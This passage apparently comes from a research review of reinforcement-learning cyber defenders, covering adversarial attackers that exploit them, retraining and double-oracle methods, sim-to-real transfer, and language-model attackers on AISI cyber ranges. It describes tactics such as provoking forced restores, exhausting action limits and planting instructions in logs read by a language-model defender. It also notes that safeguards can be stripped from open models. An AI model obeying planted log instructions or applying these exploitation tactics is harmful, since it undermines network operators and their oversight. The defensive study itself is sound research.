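Training an attacker to minimize the defender's return would not uncover this kind of weakness, because taking a server that the reward does not cover does not lower that return. A defender can have zero regret under its own reward and high regret under a measure that includes everything the operator cares about.

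### How common fixed attackers are

These problems extend beyond the CAGE challenges. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to security and checked each for 11 methodological pitfalls. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently and gave it the benefit of the doubt when the evidence was ambiguous.

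Masukawa and colleagues report that the review lists the fixed attacker among the field's most prevalent evaluation pitfalls. Each of the review's 11 pitfalls appears, at least in part, in between 28.8% and 71.2% of the papers. If the review counts fixed attackers as a separate pitfall, their figure must be in that range.

The review gives limited evidence about network defenders. Only seven of its 66 papers concern autonomous network defense, and the rest cover subjects such as malware detection and web security. McFadden and colleagues also excluded systems with several learning agents, which rules out teams like those in CAGE 4. Even so, the most common pitfall, which concerns whether training has converged, matters for any attack on a learned defender. A half-trained defender may lose to a new attacker because it has not learned the task.

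### Tests that would separate the explanations

The most informative next step would be a transfer test, which runs each trained attacker against defenders it did not train against. Trident's main CAGE 4 results cover only the four matching pairs. Running every planner's programs against every defender would cover the other 12 pairs without further training. If the attacker trained against the retrained KEEP did little damage to the other defenders, most of KEEP's loss would be regret, because a different defender could have avoided it.

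Testing Wrecker against Trident's retrained KEEP, and Trident's programs against the released KEEP, would resolve the comparison between the two attacks. If Wrecker also pushed the retrained version to around −2000, the difference between the two studies would come from the checkpoint rather than from anything Trident's planner had learned.

An attack that works on every defender may still exploit a flaw, because defenders trained on the same script may share one. The test should include defenders with different origins, such as hand-written rules that use only the normal observations. It should also include a new defender trained against the same attacker. If the new defender does much better with the same observations, the original had room to improve. If it does no better, the attack may be unstoppable or the new training may have failed.

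Evaluators could also look for flaws directly by training an attacker to increase regret. Its reward would be a reference defender's return minus the target's return against the same attack. In the invented example, X would earn 20 points and Y 450, so training would favor Y, the attacker that reveals a flaw. The result would depend on the reference defender, and an attacker could earn points by avoiding whatever that defender handles badly.

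To check a single suspicious decision, a researcher could save the simulator's state just before it and play out the rest of the episode many times with each possible action. In Meijer's CAGE 2 example, the researcher would compare restoring the enterprise server with restoring the user machine, which is what the defender chose. For a fair test, the saved states should vary in everything the defender could not have known.

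This would take many playthroughs in CAGE 4 because scores vary so much at random. If scores for the remaining parts of the episodes varied as much as KEEP's full-episode scores against Wrecker, which had a standard deviation of 321 points, detecting a 30-point difference between two actions would take about 900 playthroughs of each. The comparison would also need to separate out the points deducted for Restore requests, so that an action doesn't look worse only because it led to more of them.

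## Retraining defenders against the attackers that beat them

Once developers have an attacker that beats their defender, they can add it to the simulation and keep training the defender. This adversarial retraining usually helps against that attacker, but an operator also needs to know whether it helps against new attackers that weren't included in the training.

In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) tried retraining defenders in CAGE 2 after giving the attacker two abilities that the defenders had never faced.

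### New attack actions in CAGE 2

The first new ability is a stealth exploit, which replaces the ordinary break-in and lowers the chance of detection from 95% to 10%. The other is denial of service, which floods a machine's network services until the attacker switches it off. During the flood, the attacker can't use its ordinary actions on that machine.

Potteiger and colleagues trained attackers against two fixed defenders: CARDIFF, which won the CAGE 2 competition, and a version of KEEP for the CAGE 2 network. Each attacker learned with PPO over 500 rounds of 25 episodes, a total of 1.25 million turns. The researchers repeated each training run four times and kept the most successful attacker.

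They compared two rewards. Under the original one, the attacker gains what the defender loses, except for Restore penalties. This gives the attacker little indication of its progress toward the operational server. Meijer had worked around this by adding hand-chosen bonuses. The alternative uses a behavior tree, a structure that divides a task into subtasks and tracks whether each is running, successful or failed. The tree rewards the attacker for flooding at least three machines, breaking into an enterprise server, reaching the operational server and then disrupting it for as long as possible. In tests without denial of service, no flooding is required. The attacker also observes which part of the tree it has reached.

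The table shows the share of turns on which the attacker disrupted the operational server, averaged over 1,000 episodes. B-line and Meander scored zero against both defenders.

| New actions | CARDIFF, original reward | CARDIFF, progress reward | KEEP, original reward | KEEP, progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Denial of service | 4% | 61% | 0% | 43% |
| Stealth exploit | 7% | 72% | 14% | 71% |
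| Both | 24% | 67% | 15% | 63% |

Meijer had suggested testing the winning entries. In the first row, the winner, CARDIFF, lost control of the operational server for two thirds of the episode to an attacker that used only the original actions. KEEP held off the attacker trained against it, although the two defenders score almost the same against B-line. CARDIFF may have done worse because an attacker that resembles neither script confuses the selector it uses to choose between its policies, but Potteiger and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

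KEEP's result with denial of service is the best evidence so far that misdirection works against a CAGE 2 defender. Flooding a machine gives the attacker no access to it, and the defender's reward, as the researchers describe it, has no penalty for floods. Yet this one addition to the attacker's actions raised its success rate from 0% to 43%. Unless the floods also interfere with the defender's tools, which the researchers don't mention, they must have helped by changing what KEEP observed and how it responded. Some of the difference could be luck in training, since an attacker that failed in four runs might have succeeded in a fifth.

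### KEEP before and after retraining

Potteiger and colleagues retrained only KEEP. They left out CARDIFF because its rule for choosing between policies didn't fit their training method without major changes. For each set of actions, they trained KEEP against a mixture of the new attacker, B-line and Meander. Before retraining, KEEP scored −14.9 against B-line and −16.8 against Meander in every version of the network, because those two scripted attackers never use the new actions.

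| New actions | Return against trained attacker, before | After | Turns with server disrupted, before | After | B-line, after | Meander, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 | −35.9 | 0% | 0% | −17.8 | −21.1 |
| Denial of service | −392.4 | −21.3 | 43% | 0% | −19.1 | −21.5 |
| Stealth exploit | −757.5 | −55.2 | 71% | 8% | −24.9 | −21.7 |
| Both | −894.1 | −39.7 | 63% | 0% | −21.2 | −18.8 |

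Retraining recovered almost all the lost performance, so a defender could still counter the attacker. With the same sensors and recovery actions, the retrained KEEP lost 854 fewer points than the original to the attacker with both abilities, so the original's regret against that attacker was at least 854 points. The comparison somewhat favors the retrained version because it had practiced against this attacker, although it also had to handle the two scripts.

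After retraining, the attacker could still use the stealth exploit to disrupt the server on 8% of turns. With a detection rate of 10%, the defender often has nothing to react to, so it is unclear how much of the remaining loss any policy could avoid.

Retraining also made KEEP worse against the scripted attackers. Potteiger and colleagues call the decrease marginal, and it is small in points, at most 10 per episode, but the loss to B-line grew by 19% to 67%. The version retrained against the stealth exploit scores −24.9 against B-line, below the 12th-ranked competition entry's score of about −22. A defender that has learned to expect unseen break-ins may act on weaker evidence, which wastes points against a noisy attacker. An operator who fears stealthy intruders would probably accept the lower score, though it would be a step backward on a leaderboard.

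### Testing the repair with a new attacker

KEEP had already trained against all three attackers in its final test, and Potteiger and colleagues don't report training a new attacker against the retrained version. They conclude that retraining improved robustness to attacks that use the new actions, but their results show this for only one attacker per set of actions.

The difference follows from the definition of the worst-case value V(b), the defender's return against the attacker that hurts it most. Retraining changes the defender from b to b′, and the strongest attacker found against b may be weak against b′. A score of −39.7 shows only that V(b′) is −39.7 or lower. Every number in the table would still be correct if a new attacker reduced the retrained KEEP's return to −900.

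The missing test, training a new attacker against the repaired KEEP, would be practical because it needs about as much computation as training the first attacker, and the researchers ran all their experiments on a single workstation. Testing KEEP against the attackers from the three discarded training runs, which it never faced, would take even less computation. This would show whether KEEP had learned to resist flooding and stealth in general or only one attacker's way of using them. It would still be weaker evidence than a test with a new attacker, since the discarded attackers trained against the old KEEP and had no chance to find weaknesses that the repair introduced.

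Earlier repairs have a mixed record. The simulated runner that Gleave and colleagues retrained learned to resist the collapsing blocker, then lost just as often to a new blocker that tripped it. In the best-known case, from the board game Go, researchers trained attackers that beat KataGo, a program stronger than the best human players, by luring it into building a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs, one of which repeated the cycle of attack and retraining many times. Some repairs stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every repaired program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, so the programs had learned to avoid only particular versions of the trick.

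By contrast, the alert-inspection policy that Shah and colleagues retrained withstood a newly trained attacker after a single round. Their attacker chose one number each hour, so it had far fewer variations to discover than an attacker in Go. An attacker in CAGE 2 has more options than theirs but fewer than one in Go. It chooses among 13 machines on each of 100 turns, and it can vary which machines it floods, when it starts and which server it approaches first. The Go results make it unsafe to assume that the retrained KEEP has no other weakness, though they don't prove that it has one.

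### Double oracle with a small payoff matrix

If one round of retraining isn't enough, developers can repeat it, but a defender that trains only against the latest attacker may lose its ability to handle earlier ones. Double oracle, the method Tong and colleagues used for alert inspection, avoids this by keeping every policy that either side has trained.

The returns in this example are invented. Defender D1 trained against attacker A1 and gets a return of −20 against it. A new attacker, A2, then lowers D1's return to −100. The developers train defender D2 against A2 and measure the return for all four pairings of defender and attacker.

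| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | −20 | −100 |
| D2 | −60 | −40 |

D2 fixes the weakness to A2 but loses three times as much to A1 as D1 did. An attacker facing D2 would simply go back to A1. The defender can do better by choosing at random between its two policies at the start of each episode. If it uses D1 with probability p, its expected return is

−20p − 60(1 − p) against A1, and
−100p − 40(1 − p) against A2.

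The two are equal, at −52, when p = 0.2. No other mixture of D1 and D2 guarantees as much. The same calculation for the attacker gives 60% A1 and 40% A2. These mixtures form a Nash equilibrium of the small game, so neither side can gain by switching to another of its current policies.

Each side then trains a new policy against the other side's mixture. Suppose D1 scores −70 and D2 scores −90 against the new attacker, A3. The defender's mixture then averages 0.2 × (−70) + 0.8 × (−90) = −86 against A3, so the attacker gains 34 points by switching to A3. This possible gain is the exploitability of the defender's mixture. Suppose the new defender, D3, scores −30 against A1 and −35 against A2, an average of −32 against the attacker's mixture. The developers add both new policies to the table and measure the missing pairs.

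| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | −20 | −100 | −70 |
| D2 | −60 | −40 | −90 |
| D3 | −30 | −35 | −50 |

Neither side needs to mix agents at equilibrium any longer, because A3 is the worst attacker for D3 and D3 is the best defender against A3. The defender's guaranteed score rises only from −52 to −50, but it now holds against three attackers, and the old mixture would score −86 against the third. In the next round, the developers train a new attacker against D3 and a new defender against A3. If neither improves on −50, they stop.

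Potteiger's experiment corresponds to the first half of one round of this process, with the two scripts kept in the training mixture to prevent forgetting. The experiment has no step like the one that produced A3.

### What approximate best responses lose

The stopping rule is sound only if training finds the best response whenever one exists. In *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026) note that double oracle converges to an equilibrium of the full game when both sides compute exact best responses, but that computing these is intractable in a large network game. Like Tong and colleagues, they use reinforcement learning to approximate the best responses.

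A shortfall in the attacker's training is more dangerous than one in the defender's. Suppose some attacker could hold D3 to −200, but training stalls and produces one that holds it only to −48. The process stops, and the developers believe that D3's worst case is −50. If the defender's training stalls instead, the developers miss a better policy, but they aren't misled about the one they have.

The CAGE 2 results show a sign of such a shortfall, because adding denial of service to the original actions reduced the attacker's success against CARDIFF from 66% to 61%. Extra options can't make the best possible attack worse, since an attacker can ignore them. But the progress reward encourages the attacker to flood three machines first, and other actions may have been a better use of those turns. An attacker trained with a different reward, or without flooding, could be stronger. Potteiger and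 colleagues acknowledge that experts have to design the tree by hand.

Large networks force further compromises. MetaDOAR, the system that Lanier and Vorobeychik built, lets each side consider only a few promising machines per turn. That number grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so going from 200 machines to 20,000 raises it from 3 to 5 times a chosen constant. If the restriction never costs more than ε in expected future return at a single decision, the total loss is at most

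ε / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, that is 50 points. The bound assumes that the agent can recover the network's true state from its observations, which a defender facing stealthy break-ins often can't do.

The entries in the payoff table are estimates too, and measuring them takes many episodes. If each side starts with one policy and adds one per round, the table has 16 × 16 = 256 entries after 15 rounds, and filling it at 100 episodes per entry takes 25,600 episodes. Even then, the entries can be imprecise. In CAGE 4, KEEP's average over 100 episodes against Wrecker had a standard error of 32 points.

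Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, study how much these errors matter. An established result is that if no entry is wrong by more than τ, neither side can gain more than 2τ by deviating from the estimated equilibrium, so an error of 30 points in a single entry could allow a gain of up to 60. They prove a tighter bound that weights each error by how often the opponent's equilibrium strategy uses that entry. In the three-by-three example, the attacker plays only A3, so a mistake in D1's score against A2 does not affect the defender's regret.

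Their method simulates the entries that probably matter and predicts the others. In three artificial games, the new bounds were four to six times tighter than the old one, and the method found less exploitable equilibria than three alternatives with the same simulation budget. On two network-defense simulators, it did best at the smallest budgets. However, these bounds measure exploitability only against policies already in the table. The mixture of D1 and D2 has zero exploitability by that measure, although A3 could gain 34 points against it.

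### Measured gains from repeated training

Palmer and colleagues let each side try several learning algorithms in a round of double oracle, so one algorithm's failure is less likely to end the search early. *AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024), a poster on British defense research, gives figures for a framework of this kind from the defense company BAE Systems. The framework produces a group of defenders weighted according to the equilibrium. In CAGE 2, with PPO attackers, the defender's exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50. In PrimAITE, another training simulator, where a genetic algorithm searched for attackers, it fell from 0.01938 to 0.0036, a reduction of 81%. The simulators use different scales, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

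The poster describes the CAGE 2 result as "red unable to win", which overstates it. True exploitability can't be negative, because an attacker that finds nothing better can keep its current strategy. A value of −12.50 means the newly trained attacker did 12.5 points worse than the existing one, so the search fell short of the best response by at least that much. Miles does explain in a footnote that a value of zero or below means the search found no better response. The result is still encouraging, since the same kind of search had gained 39.52 points before the repeated training. The defender became harder to exploit with PPO, but a better-designed attacker might still succeed.

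Other recent studies report gains but don't settle this question. In *CyGym*, Lanier and Vorobeychik (2025) used double oracle in a simulation of Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign against American infrastructure, and found that equilibrium strategies tended to outperform simple heuristics for both sides. MetaDOAR later achieved higher payoffs than existing methods on large networks in the same simulator. Beating simple heuristics is much easier than withstanding an attacker trained to find the defender's remaining weaknesses.

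### Cheaper ways to prepare a defender

Training a new best response for every round may take too long, especially in a slow simulator. It is simpler to train against several kinds of attacker from the start. *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2025) tested this on simulated networks of 50 machines with two learning attackers. The ransomware attacker's goal was to control 80% of the network. The other attacker, modeled on an advanced persistent threat (a patient and well-resourced intruder), aimed to get the data on one valuable machine. Two defenders each trained against only one type of attacker. Two others faced a randomly chosen type in each training round. One of these used a single policy, and the other used a manager that switched between two sub-policies.

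The defenders with mixed training did better on average, but they still lost most of their games. The defender with a manager won 17.6% and the single-policy defender won 17.25%. The single-policy defender won 31% of its games against ransomware, which implies a win rate of about 3.5% against the other attacker. No defender won more than 4.6% against that attacker. Galinkin and colleagues partly blame their assumption that sensors catch 60% of attacks and raise false alarms 10% of the time. If so, better sensors might fix the main problem, which more varied training can't do.

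A few wins can also offset frequent losses in the defenders' average scores. The defender with a manager had a mean score of 383 because each win earned 5,000 points. When the researchers excluded the best and worst quarters of the games, its mean fell to −370. The single-policy defender did slightly better by this measure, at −326, so the study doesn't clearly favor either design.

A curriculum gives the defender easier tasks before harder ones. Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues used one to train a FARLAND defender against user-like deception, and their work suggests that this can help when the full task is too hard to learn at once. But, as Potteiger and colleagues note, the attackers in that curriculum follow fixed policies. The curriculum exposes the defender to more kinds of situations but doesn't search for the ones the defender handles worst.

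Developers can also train defenders for attacker abilities they can't yet name. In CyGym, both sides know the probability distribution of the attacker's secret exploits, but only the attacker knows which ones it has. A defender trained this way has to act sensibly under many possible surprises. The KEEP experiment instead added two specific surprises, and KEEP trained against them only after they had beaten it. The CyGym approach depends on the distribution being roughly right, and an exploit outside it would still be unexpected.

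Hicks and colleagues argued in 2026 that fixed attackers can produce brittle defenders, and suggested letting attacker and defender evolve together. Potteiger and colleagues cite this argument along with earlier work by Kunz and colleagues (2022), in which defenders trained jointly with attackers learned to reduce the attackers' progress significantly. Co-evolution avoids having to freeze one side while training the other to completion. But each side faces an opponent that keeps changing, which makes training less stable, and the latest pair of policies may be strong only against each other. To find out how exploitable the final defender is, developers would still have to freeze it and train a new attacker against it.

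Training a defender against an attacker that knows everything the defender knows can make it perform worse than training it against a less informed one. In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) trained one defender against a ransomware attacker that saw only the machines it controlled and their neighbors, and another against an attacker with the defender's own view of the network. The second defender did worse on average across the tests. It used 41.85% of its moves to restore machines, its most heavily penalized action, compared with 33.4% for the first defender, and did less to make machines harder to attack. The researchers conclude that overestimating the attacker leads to overreaction to false alarms.

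The result points to a problem with training rather than with planning for the worst case. A defender with the best guaranteed outcome against an all-knowing attacker would keep that guarantee against a less informed one, because the all-knowing attacker could always ignore its extra knowledge. This defender had learned to limit its losses rather than evict the attacker, and extending training from 3,000 episodes to as many as 10,000 made it worse. Both defenders did well against a scripted attacker that neither had faced in training. Developers could therefore start with an attacker whose knowledge is realistic, so that the defender learns how to win, and add better-informed attackers later, though the study didn't test that order.

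## Relying on learned defenders against automated attackers

Retraining can fix a defender's weaknesses against known attackers, but the practical risk also depends on where such defenders are deployed and who can practice attacking them. Almost none are used outside research. Rice and colleagues know of no production network that uses a response policy learned through reinforcement learning, and the surveys they cite describe the field as being at the research stage.

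### What operators run today

Operators automate their responses with playbooks, which are fixed lists of steps that run when a particular alert appears. Some playbooks isolate or rebuild a machine without human approval. Commercial response platforms have begun to use machine learning in choosing responses, though not necessarily a policy learned by trial and error.

Playbooks have the same weakness that lies behind Meijer's forced Restores, because an intruder who can trigger the right alert can make a playbook take a server offline. The operator can at least read the playbook to see which alerts have that effect, whereas a neural network doesn't come with a list of them.

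Military research has gone somewhat further. A British defense program that began in 2021 put a learned defender on a physical test rig of sensors, servers, laptops and a small robot, where it responded to a real attack. This was a demonstration rather than a deployment, since the program aimed to equip military platforms two generations ahead.

A vendor or an army could still be keeping a system secret, but the most realistic recent experiment fits Rice and colleagues' account. *FOE-Dreamer* describes a defender for "operational networks", which it defines as emulated networks that run real software, without real users or intruders.

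Language models may reach production first. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes a national coordination center exploring how to use the newest general-purpose AI models for defense across the public sector.

### What an attacker would need

Training an attacker as Meijer did takes far too much practice to do on the victim's own network. The FOE-Dreamer defender acts on real machines and makes one decision every 5 seconds. At that pace, the 2 million steps that Meijer's attacker took against the finished defender would last 116 days, and Trident's 1.2 million turns against one CAGE 4 defender would last 69 days. The intruder would be attacking the whole time, and a security team would probably notice long before the training finished.

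The same practice becomes feasible for an attacker who has a copy of the defender. The FOE-Dreamer paper reports running eight replicas of its network side by side on a cloud platform. Eight replicas would cut Meijer's 116 days to about two weeks, plus up to three days for resetting the machines between episodes, and nobody at the victim's company would see the practice. If a vendor sold one trained policy to many customers, an attacker could buy the product once, practice in private, and then use the result against any customer running the same version.

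The attacker would still have to guess the customer's network, unless they could build a simulator from recordings of it. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023) describes a system that builds such simulators automatically, using traces from an emulated network. In its first version, collecting enough traces took as much activity on the emulated network as fully training an agent there. To avoid this, the developers then combined training in the simulator with training on the emulated network. They owned the network they were recording, but an intruder would have to gather the traces without getting caught.

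Frequent updates also help the defender, since a new version may no longer respond as the attacker practiced for. Updates help less when versions share a weakness. Wrecker, for example, did heavy damage to both KEEP and H-MARL Expert, although their designs are quite different.

Randomizing individual actions seems to offer little protection, because KEEP already samples its actions at random and Wrecker still beat it badly. Switching at random between separately trained policies is more promising, provided the policies fail in different situations.

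Failed attempts are riskier for a real intruder than for a simulated one. In CAGE 2 and CAGE 4, the defender can't remove the attacker's foothold, so the attacker loses only time when a break-in fails. A company that noticed the same failure could disconnect the machine and fix the vulnerability.

These obstacles probably keep most intruders from building a tailor-made attacker against a defender that an organization trains on its own private network and updates often. A mass-market product with a frozen policy is much more exposed. Secrecy protects a defender from attacks that depend on its particular habits, but an intruder who is good at attacking networks in general can do damage without a copy of it. Wrecker, for example, did about as much damage to H-MARL Expert as Trident's attacker did, without any training against it.

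### Moving between simulators and running networks

An attacker or defender that does well in a simulator may fail on real machines. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) reports that in an early test of CybORG, which used three machines in a line, about a third of the attempts to move trained agents from the simulator to the matching emulated network failed. The FOE-Dreamer paper cites the same result as a 66% success rate. Three machines are too few to support a general failure rate, though a larger network would give more chances for a mismatch.

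Some mismatches come from what a simulator leaves out. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) notes that CAGE 2 lacks the range of actions a human defender would have. A real operator facing Meijer's diversion might disable one stolen account and leave both machines running. An attack that works because the simulated defender can't do this might fail in practice.

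The most detailed recent evidence concerns attackers. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained attack policies in CyberWheel and ran them in other simulators without further training. Simulators describe machines and actions differently, so the researchers translated these descriptions into a shared format based on the stages of an attack. One version added an encoder, a neural network that makes observations from two simulators statistically similar. The table shows how often each policy won in CyberWheel and in NetSecGame, a fairly similar simulator.

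| Attack policy | Wins in CyberWheel | Wins in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | 0.2% |
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Translation | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Translation and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% |

The translated policy won almost every episode in CyberWheel, where it was trained, and about half as many in NetSecGame, the new simulator. Saika and colleagues emphasize that the encoder shrinks this gap from 51.7 percentage points to 15.3. It does so by lowering the win rate in CyberWheel, without improving the one in NetSecGame.

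The encoder mattered much more in CyberBattleSim, which differs more from CyberWheel. There the policy with the encoder won all 20 test episodes, and the policy with translation alone won none, because it effectively did nothing. All 20 episodes used one simple chain of machines, so a branching network might give a different result.

The evidence about real machines is weaker. Saika and colleagues compared the mix of actions that their transferred policies chose with the mix chosen by a policy running on an emulated network. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two mixes are identical, was 0.085 and 0.087 for two transferred policies and 0.111 for an untransferred one. The researchers take this as support for transfer to real networks, but two attackers can use the same proportions of scans and break-ins and succeed at very different rates. The paper reports no win rate for transferred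 policies on the emulated network and leaves direct emulation as an open problem.

These were also general attack policies. An adversarial policy might transfer less well, because it needs the network to behave as it did during training and the defender to make the same mistake. The encoder doesn't need examples of successful attacks on the new network, but it does need observations collected there by acting at random, which would be a noisy way to begin an intrusion.

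FOE-Dreamer avoids the transfer problem by training a defender directly on an emulated network of eight machines, with real services, working exploits and scripted users. Real interactions are slow, so the defender learns a model of how the network responds and trains mostly on episodes generated by that model. Three days of training allowed at most about 4,100 real episodes across the eight replicas. The tests used a cautious attacker, which withdraws at the first sign of a decoy, and a bold one, which continues if the target looks valuable. Scores closer to zero are better.

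| Defender | Cautious attacker | Bold attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |
| Rainbow (standard learning algorithm) | −102 | −76 |
| IQN (standard learning algorithm) | −118 | −84 |
| Hand-written rules | −138 | −88 |
| No action | −178 | −285 |

Learning on running machines is therefore feasible, at least at this scale. However, during training the researchers told FOE-Dreamer what the attacker had actually done, information the other learners lacked. A company training a defender on real intrusions would rarely have such a complete record.

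The results provide little evidence about exploitation because both attackers follow scripts, the defender trained against both, and the researchers excluded attackers that adapt to the defender and attacks on its learned components. The learned component that estimates the type of attacker from recent alerts looks like an obvious target. In a reduced version of the system, removing this estimate lowered performance by 16 points against the cautious attacker and 10 against the bold one. An intruder could act cautiously until the defender had settled on an estimate and then rush for the database.

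Even without such tricks, the defender sometimes alternated between isolating and rebooting machines while its assessment of the cautious attacker was still uncertain. This interrupted users for no benefit. The behavior resembles the loop of forced Restores in CAGE 2, but here the machines ran real software. The researchers didn't count how often it happened, and nobody has tested whether an attacker could provoke it on purpose.

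McFadden and colleagues warn that the gap between simulated and operational performance can give users of learned defenders a false sense of security. Outsiders often can't check for this gap because only 27 of the 66 papers in their review fully define the learning problem, including what the agent observes, what it can do and how it earns its reward.

### What AI attackers can do

The attackers most likely to test a deployed defender are general-purpose language models that operate ordinary hacking tools. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures their abilities on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first full success in April 2026, on a 32-step attack called The Last Ones that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding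 past earlier projections* (2026) covers the May results, which include Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system. The newest range, Zero Energy, followed in December.

| Range | Date in 2026 | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
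| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The first two ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. A later AISI comparison of openly available models describes the ranges the same way.

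Zero Energy is a harder target. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate Windows domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated endpoint protection, which blocks suspicious activity on each machine. AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

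Even this range had no security team and no incident response, human or automated. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. A configuration error also gave the models access to internal systems from the start, so they did not have to break in from outside. Mathur points out in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that they still had no login credentials.

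The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions that the test results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. It also notes, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Both points seem right. The tests show that an AI attacker can defeat strong static defenses, but not how it would fare against a defender that isolates machines during the attack.

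*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a separate benchmark, found that leading AI systems could alter their malicious code to evade defenses on individual machines. This is a narrower skill than misleading a defender that watches the whole network.

None of these tests included a defender trained by reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether a language model would find a blind spot in one. AISI's description of the Zero Energy runs suggests that models may be able to. The models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar services, tested them with experiments, and applied what they learned to other systems. They could use the same approach to learn how a defender reacts to an alert, perhaps within a single intrusion instead of over 20,000 practice episodes. Trident's untrained planner, a far smaller model, had already written programs that badly damaged two CAGE 4 defenders.

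Safeguards on commercial models may hold back some attackers, but perhaps not for long. Anyone who runs an open model can remove its safeguards, and the NCSC expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027. It cites AISI's estimate that open models trail the leading ones by four to six months.

### Defenders built on language models

A defender built on a language model can reason about an unfamiliar attack, which should make it less dependent on the behavior of one scripted attacker. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) provides the best direct evidence that such defenders help. It compared the same scenarios with and without active AI defenders. Depending on the scenario, attackers succeeded in 41–100% of attempts without defenders and in 0–55% with them, so they remained a serious threat in the worst scenario.

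The paper also argues that defense will improve as much as attack because both sides use the same improving models. Comparing ranges with and without defenders can't establish this. A better model might help one side more than the other, because a defender has to keep users working and avoid false alarms, while an attacker may need only one route.

An intruder can also plant instructions in the logs that a language-model defender reads, a weakness that a neural network trained on alert counts doesn't have. Apart from the AIOpsDoom test mentioned earlier, there is little direct evidence of how well this works against defenders.

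Attackers' access to the model may also be a bigger problem with language models. If a defender runs on a widely available model, an attacker can practice against that model without buying the security product. The vendor's instructions and the customer's network would remain secret, but the attacker could still learn much about how the model tends to behave. Language models therefore seem to change how an intruder can exploit a defender, without removing the problem.

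### Safeguards and the time they cost

Human approval is the most familiar safeguard, but also the slowest. If an analyst took ten minutes to approve each action, the FOE-Dreamer defender would miss 120 decisions during each wait, more than the 100 in an entire test episode. In the security center that Shah and colleagues studied, an average wait of an hour was normal. An attacker who can flood the alert queue might also bury the requests for approval.

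Whether such delays matter depends on the attack. An hour's wait is a small part of the median Zero Energy run, which took 15.4 hours. But the model may have spent much of that time on research that produced no alerts, so the visible part of the attack could be much shorter. An operator could require approval only for the actions that would do the most harm if mistaken. On the FOE-Dreamer network, isolating a machine took less than a second, a reboot took 2 to 6 seconds, and restoring all eight machines took 35 to 90 seconds. Isolation destroys nothing on the machine, so the defender could isolate an ordinary workstation immediately and ask before wiping it. For a server that the whole company depends on, even isolation may need approval.

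Overrides also need careful timing. In CAGE 4, an instruction that arrives while an agent is busy has no effect. When Rice and colleagues tested a scripted supervisor against Wrecker, holding its instructions until the agent was free improved KEEP's score by 172.7 points and H-MARL Expert's by 316.3. Avoiding Restore penalties accounted for only a small part of these gains. The supervisor was a program, so the result doesn't measure how well a person would do, but a person's instructions would also be lost if the system discarded them.

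Limits on disruptive actions don't slow the defender until it reaches them. A limit of three rebuilds an hour would stop an attacker from keeping servers offline by forcing endless Restores. But an attacker could use up the limit by provoking three rebuilds of unimportant machines and then attack the database, and the defender would have to wait for the next hour or for a person. FOE-Dreamer shows how a defender can run out of a limited action by accident. Against the bold attacker, the defender sometimes used both of its available decoys in the first 30 steps and had none left when the attacker moved to another machine. Separate limits for important and unimportant machines would make it harder for an attacker to exhaust the limit deliberately.

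A rule-based fallback adds almost no delay, because a simple rule runs at least as fast as a neural network, but it defends the network less well. The hand-written rules on the FOE-Dreamer network scored 90 points worse than the learned defender against the cautious attacker and 50 points worse against the bold one. Those rules isolate any machine that touches a decoy or raises an escalation alert, so an intruder who can provoke such alerts can exploit the rules too. The fallback also needs a trigger, such as the learned defender isolating and rebooting the same machine three times. That trigger would interrupt the loop described above, but an attacker who preferred to face the rules could set it off deliberately.

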